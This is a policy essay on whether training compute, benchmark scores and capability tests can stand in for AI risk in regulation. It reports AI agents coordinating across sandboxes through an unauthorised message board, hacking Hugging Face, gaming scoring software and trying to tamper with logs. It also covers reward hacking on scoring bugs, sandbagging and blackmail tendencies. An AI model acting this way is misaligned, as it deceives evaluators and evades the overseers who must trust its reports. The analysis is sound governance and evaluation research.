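Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so testers can't correct for a low limit by adding a fixed amount. Over the past year, the time horizon of leading models rose about 60% more steeply with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tester who kept the lower limit would underestimate both how good the models are and how fast they are improving.

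AISI thinks that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. That would explain why the extra computation made no difference on the medical test. It may also make little difference in practical biology, where the model has to wait for a person to run an experiment.

The software around a model also affects its test scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to find its way through unfamiliar environments. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore about nine points behind Fable 5.2 or 21 points ahead, depending on which of its scores we use.

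To compare two models fairly, testers should give them the same setup, although it may suit one better than the other. To find out how dangerous a model could be, they should use the best setup they can build, because attackers will do the same. Published scores are often meant for comparison, so a regulator who reads them as an upper limit on what a model can do will miss some dangerous models.

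Other errors make models look stronger than they are. A model may have seen the test questions during training, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. In 2025 METR caught models exploiting bugs in its scoring software to get impossibly high scores without doing the task. Testers can detect this kind of cheating by reading through a model's work, which a regulator who receives only the final score can't do.

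### AI research in tests and in practice

Of the dangerous skills, AI research is the closest to general capability. It consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, which are also common subjects in general benchmarks. This overlap helps explain why the index from Ho and colleagues was such a good predictor of the length of task a model could complete. In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science and computer use, and found that models were improving at generally similar rates across them.

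Scores on different tests do not always rise together. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and programming problems, but when METR tested both models on tasks that require a model to work independently, R1 did not do substantially better. Someone who judged R1 by its mathematics scores would have overestimated how well it could work on its own.

The largest errors appear when people extrapolate from a general index to work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with ones based on data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. The index implied that the best models in early September could complete 26.7-hour tasks, while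 OpenAI's data gave a horizon of about 12 minutes.

Naam finds that this error is growing, so the index also gives the wrong rate of progress. A company that used it to forecast when its models would reach a threshold for automated research would predict too early a date. If the error were constant, it wouldn't affect how models rank, and a company could correct it by dividing every estimate by 33.

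Some of the gap may come from the tasks, because some of the work that employees assign may be impossible. Naam's time horizons require an 80% success rate. If a quarter of the requests lacked necessary information, even a perfect researcher would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no time horizon. Naam responds to this objection, but it is still a reason not to treat the 12-minute figure as the limit of what the models can do. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models might be doing better.

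How capable an AI system appears depends heavily on the standard of success, as OpenAI's own descriptions show. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the performance of OpenAI's agents was still uneven.

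Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports some of the November figures. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models. The two announcements don't contradict each other, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task can still fail at half of the three-hour ones. A model could meet a threshold based on whether it "can" do research but miss one that requires it to succeed most of the time.

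### Trials with programmers

In the best-known controlled trial in this area, AI tools that did well on programming benchmarks slowed developers down. In 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools were from early 2025 and are far behind the ones developers use today.

METR found one reason in a separate study that year. Automatic scoring usually checks only whether a program works, while a project's maintainers also care about tests, formatting and code quality. Models often wrote code that passed the automatic checks but that people had to spend time fixing before it was ready to use.

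METR has struggled to repeat the trial with newer tools, partly because so many developers now rely on AI that those who agree to work without it may not be typical. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at the same time. If an agent takes two hours on a task while the developer works on three others, the time per task is a poor measure of how much AI has helped.

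Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was that large. Better models have therefore made one of the strongest kinds of evidence harder to collect, just as companies need it to decide whether they have crossed a threshold.

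### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier collection, in which most tasks had a clear right answer.

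Time horizons are hard to measure on long tasks because they depend on accurate data about how long people take. METR normally has people do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nobody succeeded at some tasks, so METR estimated how long those would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for such uncertainties. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An eight-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

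These results make time horizons much better for following a trend than for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Even the trend is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

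Open-ended tasks raise a different problem, because people have to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

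Skills such as choosing a good research direction matter because researchers spend much of their time deciding which ideas are worth testing. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these skills than to programming and mathematics. A general index made up mostly of tasks with checkable answers could therefore keep rising quickly while models improved only slowly at choosing research directions.

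People disagree about whether this weakness would hold back automated research. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further. But people at Anthropic still supply much of the judgement, so the study can't show what would happen without them. OpenAI also says its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

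The models' judgement seems to be improving. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Ratings like these show the direction of change but not its speed, because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

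## What is lost when a proxy stands in for risk

Even a perfect test of dangerous capability would not measure a model's risk. Two models can have the same training compute and the same scores on every test, yet one may cause far more harm because more people use it, its safeguards are weaker, or anyone can download it.

### An example of expected harm

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company offers a model to 10 million people. Each year 100 of them (one in 100,000) try to use it for a serious crime. The safeguards stop 90. The other ten get help from the model, which is capable enough that one of them succeeds. Each successful crime costs $5 million, so the expected harm is $5 million a year.

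The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | People who try | People who get help | Successful crimes | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1 | $5 million |
| Capability: two in ten succeed | 100 | 10 | 2 | $10 million |
| Access: 100 million users | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | $50 million |
| Safeguards: 99 in 100 stopped | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | $0.5 million |
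| Open weights: users remove the safeguards | 100 | 100 | 10 | $50 million |

A capability test would detect only the change in capability. The models in the last three rows have the same compute and scores as the original, so a system based on either would put them all in the same tier, even though their expected harm differs by a factor of up to 100.

The factors also affect one another. Improving the safeguards from 90% to 99% saves $4.5 million a year while the company controls access, but nothing once people can download the model and remove the safeguards.

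*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar multiplication for models that AI companies use internally: effective compute × autonomy × reach. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.8 scores 7.2 × 10^25. A model with the same effective compute but an autonomy of 0.3 and a reach of 0.1 scores 3 × 10^24, which is 24 times lower. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models, because a company can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems.

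### Tendencies, safeguards and setting

A model's tendencies are what it is inclined to do, not what it can do. Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with similarly high knowledge scores differed in how reliably they avoided blackmail and leaking secrets, from almost never to always. Vanschoren warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, that a model can score below the most advanced models on general tests and still have dangerous tendencies. Training data is one source of such tendencies. Cohere, an AI developer, points out in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that a model trained on toxic or biased text can reproduce it no matter how little compute its training used.

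Regulators can't easily add a model's tendencies to the criteria for a tier, because the tests for them are immature. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow subject, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

The documented harm from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, depended on safeguards and setting. Around the start of 2026, xAI gave Grok a feature for editing images on the social network X. Users could undress real people in photographs with a short typed instruction, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 65% were sexualised, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made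 over 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards". The ability to make sexualised deepfakes was not new, since other websites already hosted collections of them, but The New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days surpassed those collections. This surge followed a new product feature on a large social network, and neither a compute threshold nor a test of general capability would have given warning of it.

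A widely used model can also do harm without being misused. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, consider a chatbot with a slight political bias. If it changed the opinion of one user in 1,000, it would sway 10 of 10,000 users but 200,000 of 200 million. It would not need to be especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already, but they don't expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe. A regulator whose high tier exists only to prevent catastrophes could therefore reasonably leave reach out of its criteria.

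### Open weights, many agents and later changes

Access to Kimi K3.1 Pro was restricted until Moonshot published its weights 12 days after release. Publishing them did not change the model, its training compute or its test scores, but it let anyone copy the model, retrain it and run it where Moonshot could not monitor or stop them.

Testers often examine one copy of a model at a time, while companies run thousands. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Within four hours they had developed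 a cheat that worked throughout a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

A test of a single agent could not have revealed this cooperation, and running 1,200 agents does not increase a model's training compute. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour like this comes from particular reinforcement learning runs. If it does, two models with equal compute and skill could behave very differently because only one of them went through a flawed run.

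A model's risk can also change after its developer has assigned it to a tier. The EU's one-third rule for modified models is based on compute, but a firm can alter a model's behaviour with very little compute, for example by fine-tuning on a small dataset or connecting the model to new tools. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, has studied the alternative of treating a modified model as new when its behaviour changes. That would catch serious modifications that use little compute, though someone would have to test the model after each modification.

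The EU considers many of these factors, but mostly after sorting models into tiers. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks providers to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must also examine the model's tendencies and what its surroundings allow it to do. These commitments apply only to systemic risk models. If a model is dangerous because of its tendencies or setting but took little compute to train, its provider may never have to do the assessment that would reveal the danger. The European Commission acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach or the software around them, but it has not yet announced any such designation.

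### Stopping just below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) calls this boundary compliance and defines it as:

0 ≤ legal threshold − firm's risk ≤ small margin

If the definition uses compute instead of risk, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a margin of 5%, it covers models trained with between 9.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. These models are hardly safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but their developers avoid the stricter duties.

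The strength of this temptation depends on the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and another that it costs up to 17% of development costs. For a model that costs €30 million to develop, the first maximum is a little over 1% of the budget and the second is €5.1 million. Few developers would redesign a model to save €400,000, but some might to save €5.1 million.

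A developer can also keep improving its model through work that the rule does not count. Yew and colleagues compare this to how seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops. The producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. In AI, a developer could distil a large model into a small one or, if the rule limits pretraining loss, put more effort into reinforcement learning.

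Having two thresholds creates another way to avoid reporting. The rescinded US order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for others. Cohere warned that a developer could keep its share of biological data low to avoid the stricter threshold. Suppose 6 trillion of a model's 10 trillion training tokens were biological. Adding 3 trillion tokens of ordinary text would cut the biological share from 60% to 46% without removing any biological data. The developer could then use up to a thousand times more compute before having to report the model.

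Some developers might hide their compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how a malicious developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies. Unlike the other strategies, this would break EU law, which counts training operations wherever they take place. The split would be difficult to detect unless the companies shared information.

There is little evidence that AI developers do any of this. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such behaviour under the AI Act and relied largely on precedents from other fields. An investigator could look for an unusual cluster of models just below a threshold, but laboratories keep their compute figures secret. Anthropic's disclosure was a rare exception, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged it had a competitive downside. The low totals Anthropic disclosed could result from gaming or efficient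 training, but gaming is less likely because Anthropic supports a lower threshold, which would cover more of its own models.

### Lessons from bank rules

Mehta recommends moving thresholds because developers would find it harder to time releases around them. The paper draws on banking, where regulators saw firms adapt to fixed thresholds. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* is less optimistic, and hypothesises that if regulators move a threshold after they see harm or clustering, firms will look for the new cutoff instead of becoming safer. The two views may apply to different designs, since a developer can more easily plan around a threshold that officials revise once a year than one that depends on what its rivals train next month.

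Replacing a simple threshold with a fuller calculation of risk doesn't remove the incentive to game it. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, and Mehta notes that they choose favourable assumptions when they calculate these with their own models. International rules now limit the benefit by requiring banks to use a figure that is at least 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta proposes that AI companies disclose both their own score and a standardised one, so that anyone can see the gap.

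Koessler and colleagues expect the same problem if regulators set limits on estimated risk, since companies would benefit from artificially low estimates. A crude number at least gives auditors something definite to check, and Larsen and colleagues consider pretraining loss less gameable than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, even though developers can manipulate the loss.

### Passing or failing a test on purpose

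When a test determines a model's tier, the developer's incentive depends on what the test measures. If good results on a safety test keep a model in the low tier, the developer can train it on similar questions until it passes, whether or not it behaves better elsewhere. The industry group MLCommons keeps some prompts in its safety benchmark private to prevent this, according to Vanschoren. If high scores on a hacking test put a model in the high tier, the developer instead benefits from a low score.

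The simplest way for a developer to get a low score is to choose the tests, which Yew and colleagues call benchmark shopping. A developer whose model led the field on 12 of 20 benchmarks could show the regulator only the other eight. The AI Act makes this possible because it does not specify which benchmarks show "high impact capabilities".

A developer could also make the model itself underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues compare it to the devices Volkswagen installed to lower its cars' emissions during official tests. They cite researchers who fine-tuned language models so that a password controlled the models' benchmark scores. A tester without the password could badly misjudge such a model.

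A model can sandbag even when its developer is honest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that a developer may try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it, or may train a model not to refuse requests and accidentally teach it to give poor answers instead. A model might also underperform deliberately. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) builds a mathematical model of safety testing in which a rational agent does best by hiding its ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to.

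Psychologists have a method for catching people who fake memory problems, and *Below-Chance Blindness* considers applying it to AI. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses should get about 25 right. The chance of guessing ten or fewer correctly is about one in 7,000, so a person who scores ten probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers. A model that always picks the first option will still score about 25% if the testers have shuffled the answers, so it looks as if it doesn't know them. The method would also miss a model that could score 90% but aimed for 50%.

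Another technique makes small random changes to a model's weights. This can raise the score of a model that is sandbagging, apparently because it disrupts the underperformance. But testers need access to the weights to do this, and outside evaluators can often use the model only through an online service.

These experiments show that models can hide their abilities, but not that any developer has used this to keep a model in a lower tier. Regulators have reason to check for sandbagging, but they can't yet estimate how common it is.

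### What false alarms cost small developers

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small firm's budget. A bill of €400,000 is 2% of a €20 million budget but 0.02% of a €2 billion one. David Sacks used this argument against a 10^25 FLOPs threshold on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Mehta, who supports much stricter oversight of the largest laboratories, also warns that heavy compliance costs can protect those laboratories from competition.

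A compute threshold may produce false alarms for particular kinds of model as well as for small firms. Cohere notes that multilingual models tend to need more compute for each language they add. A model could cross the threshold because it covers 50 languages, while an equally capable English-only model stays below it. Cohere has an interest in this point because it develops multilingual models. It also worries that safety staff would work on the threshold's requirements instead of on present harms such as bias and misinformation.

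So far these effects are mostly predictions. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether small developers have abandoned projects or just spent more on paperwork.

### What discretion costs

A regulator could avoid some false alarms by weighing many factors, but two careful officials might then disagree about the same model. Suppose they apply Mehta's formula to a model with an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. One rates its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.4, which gives a score of 2 × 10^25. The other chooses 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 4.8 × 10^25. If the high tier began at 3 × 10^25, the model's tier would depend on which official scored it. Mehta therefore wants standard tables so that any trained evaluator would choose the same values, but these would bring back some of the rigidity of a fixed threshold.

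Discretion also leaves more room for politics. Mehta points out that US regulators tightened the framework for designating financial institutions as important to the whole financial system in 2023, then proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. An official with similar power over AI companies could use it to punish a firm that had fallen out of political favour. When the Trump administration restricted individual models in 2026, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had treated companies equally because there were no published criteria.

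Multi-factor tests also take longer. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can't count users until after release. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports of user numbers, which would come too late to prevent harm in the first weeks. Grok, for example, produced its three million images in 11 days.

Firms can also game vague standards. Under the AI Act, a firm that uses a high-risk system takes on the provider's responsibilities if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system, a standard that critics consider hard to measure. Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could use prompts to get the same effect as fine-tuning, then argue that it had modified nothing. A large company can pay lawyers to make such arguments, but a small developer may be better off with a clear threshold that it knows it won't cross.

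## Using a proxy as a first filter, and what could supplement it

A crude measure does less damage if regulators use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on this ground. They want regulators to use compute to select models for notification and testing, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards a developer needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. US environmental officials start an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then study the site more thoroughly.

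On this view, a crude proxy should trigger only light duties that are easy to undo. A developer might have to protect its model against theft as soon as the model crosses the compute threshold, but should be able to relax that protection if tests show the model is safe.

The main alternative is to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are obviously not dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If nobody can predict such jumps, it makes sense to look for them in the largest models.

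### How the premises hold up in 2026

Heim and Koessler call the link between compute and risk the most important and perhaps most controversial premise of their argument. In 2024 they thought that post-training could be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute, but was unlikely to let a model match one with orders of magnitude more. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet on the scale that Ho and colleagues devised, the gap between them is equivalent to about 80 times more compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while pretraining drove progress, regulators could track the scarce resources it needed and roughly predict what the next model could do, and that they may lose this ability.

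Developers can still measure compute easily, but the result now depends more on the counting rules. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because later training usually added about 1%, but for DeepSeek's R1-Zero it added about 20%.

Developers still know the size of a planned pretraining run in advance, though they may not know the final training total. If a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds reinforcement learning that uses 30% as much compute, the total comes to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. The company would find out before release, in time for testing but too late to take precautions during pretraining.

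Ansari found that regulators rely on the companies' own figures, so outside checks are still mostly hypothetical. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer bought without seeing its code or data. A bill for 10^27 operations could cover one enormous training run or a hundred smaller ones, but a bill for 5 × 10^24 shows that the customer can't have trained a model above 10^25 operations with that provider. Billing records are therefore better for showing that small developers fall below a threshold than for classifying large developers' models.

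Compute is hard to evade in the sense that a developer who cuts it without changing methods gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as progress, not evasion. That is fair to the developer, but the regulator still misses a model that better algorithms keep below the compute threshold. According to Transformer, a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it. But a company can also stay below the threshold without lying, by distilling a model or letting it reason for longer.

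The defence also assumes that only rich companies cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and that the computing AI chips delivered per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026, which many start-ups could afford. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected the burden to stay low because few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April. Several models can come from one pretraining run, but evaluators still have to examine each one.

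The last premise is that compute only triggers scrutiny. This is mostly true of the EU's rules, although they also require providers to reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler accept such requirements if the measures depend on test results. Some proposals for international agreements go much further. Four of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above a compute threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The filter defence doesn't support such bans, because no later test could correct the threshold's result. It also doesn't describe the Trump administration's practice of holding back models on what the advocacy group ARI (2026) calls unspecified criteria.

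### Separate jobs for compute, capability and risk thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Koessler and colleagues propose a different compromise at each stage. The table shows the role they propose for each measure, alongside Heim and Koessler's preliminary ratings.

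| Threshold based on | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Select models for scrutiny and early precautions |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Trigger further safeguards or a pause |
| Estimated risk | High | Low | Help set the capability thresholds and inform decisions |

An invented example shows how a risk threshold can set a capability threshold. A government decides that AI may add at most two successful attacks of a certain kind per year. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, and one succeeds. If a model doesn't change the number of attempts, it can raise the success rate from 1% to 3% before it reaches the limit. Experts then work out how well a model would have to perform on a test to have that effect, and that performance becomes the capability threshold.

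Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Regulators can express biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, and somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider governments the most legitimate choice.

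### Models the filter never flags

If only the models flagged by a first filter get further tests, those tests can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. A compute filter flags 60 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Evaluators have a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags one harmless model in nine.

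| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Filter, then test | 60 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Filter, then a perfect test | 60 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 109 |

Adding the test to the filter removes 40 of the 45 false alarms. But even a perfect test would miss five dangerous models, because the filter doesn't flag them for testing. The share of dangerous models caught is the share that the filter flags times the share of those that the test detects, here 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

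Testing every model catches four more dangerous models than testing only those the filter selects, but it takes 940 more tests and raises 104 more false alarms. If each test costs $200,000, the extra tests cost $188 million, or $47 million for each additional dangerous model caught. That could be a good price for preventing a catastrophe, but a better filter might catch nearly as many of them for less money.

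A regulator may also overrate its filter, because if officials examine only flagged models, every dangerous model they find will be one the filter caught. They could also test a random sample of the unflagged models, but a sample of 50 from the 940 would have only a 24% chance of including any of the five dangerous ones. They would do better to choose unflagged models with surprisingly strong public results.

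### Thresholds that move

Regulators can revise a fixed threshold from time to time or write a formula that moves it automatically. When revising it, they have to weigh better algorithms, which favour a lower threshold, against any reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models just above it are harmless or that society's defences have improved. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips are a weaker reason to raise it, since they let smaller firms train models that reach the threshold but don't make those models any safer.

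Revisions can also come too late. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a definite interval for doing so.

A formula avoids this delay. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, an option Kumar and Manning later studied. The regulator then needs a reliable figure for that run, which developers usually keep secret. The main objection is that a rival's larger run can move a dangerous model out of the tier. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 is above it. If another company then trains a model on 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the first model falls below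 it, although it is as dangerous as before.

Regulators could also change what they measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used per answer. At the cautious end of Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, 1,000 times more compute per answer is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, so compute per answer would get two-thirds the weight of training compute. This rule would require developers to declare the most compute a model can use on one task, but they can't control that amount once they publish the model's parameters.

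### Several triggers joined by "or"

A law can cover any model that meets at least one of several criteria. Transformer says that versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models above a compute threshold, models above a cost threshold, and models with capabilities similar to those above the compute threshold. It calls this kind of rule "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because AI changes so fast.

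A regulator would make the capability trigger definite by naming the tests, the test conditions and the threshold score. The developer would calculate compute before training and report scores before release. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a capability trigger flags another 40, including four of the five dangerous models that the compute filter missed. Evaluators would then test 100 models and catch about 15 of the 20 dangerous ones, almost as many as if they had tested all 1,000.

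Adding a second trigger works only if it is good at catching what compute misses. A general benchmark could catch an efficient chatbot but not a specialised biological model. Developers might also deliberately hold scores down. Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as an initial filter because the results come too late, but that objection is weaker when a compute trigger already covers the early stages.

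Other triggers could depend on how people will access the model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch widely used models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower compute threshold for open models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

### Rules for developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons for this approach. Thresholds written before reasoning models existed would not have captured them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. And if models one day learn continuously, there may be no finished model to classify.

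The regulator would choose a measure of size, such as yearly spending on AI research or total compute, and check it every year. A developer above the threshold would have duties for all its advanced AI work, including models it uses only internally. The revenue tests in California and New York, by contrast, only narrow a group that a compute threshold has already selected.

A developer's total compute would include the failed experiments and teacher models that a count for a single model can leave out. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, mostly for research, and trains each of its products on 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A model threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover none of its products, while a developer threshold of 10^26 FLOP a year would cover the company. Accounts and computing bills could supply most of the evidence, and nobody would have to assign each operation to a model.

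The main objection to a developer rule is that small firms can build dangerous models too. The rule would also need a definition of advanced AI work, or it might cover a bank that spends heavily on software to detect fraud.

### Capability tests by outside evaluators

The models that a first filter selects still have to be tested. Anterola and colleagues propose a hacking test that outside evaluators could run on any company's model. The model attacks a simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps to break into completely. The evaluators set the software, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. A model that completes the whole attack even once would need stronger safeguards.

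No model from before 2026 had managed this. In tests of models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. A shared rule would have put both in the same tier. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its own policy and introduced safeguards, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because that policy has no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues try to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success meets this condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so its tier could depend on how many attempts the evaluators chose. A rule requiring a minimum success rate would be less sensitive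 to this choice.

Outside testing needs skilled evaluators and access to the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* objects that tests are expensive, that evaluators lack standard methods and that developers have been reluctant to give them deep access. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no single test that still separates the best models, is widely accepted by evaluators and covers the whole path to an attack.

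*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure for AI systems in safety-critical uses such as automatic braking. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of situations in which it applies. Evaluators then use statistical tests to put an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. With simple random testing, about 3,000 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Because the procedure treats failures as accidents, as aviation rules do, it gives little assurance against an attacker who keeps searching for a request that gets past a safeguard.

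### Turning scores into expected harm

A risk model tries to estimate how much harm a test result implies. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how a model as capable as Mythos Preview would change each one. For ransomware attacks and similar break-ins at large companies, they assume that 50,000 attempts a year would rise by 10%, that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed and that each success would cost $4 million:

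50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

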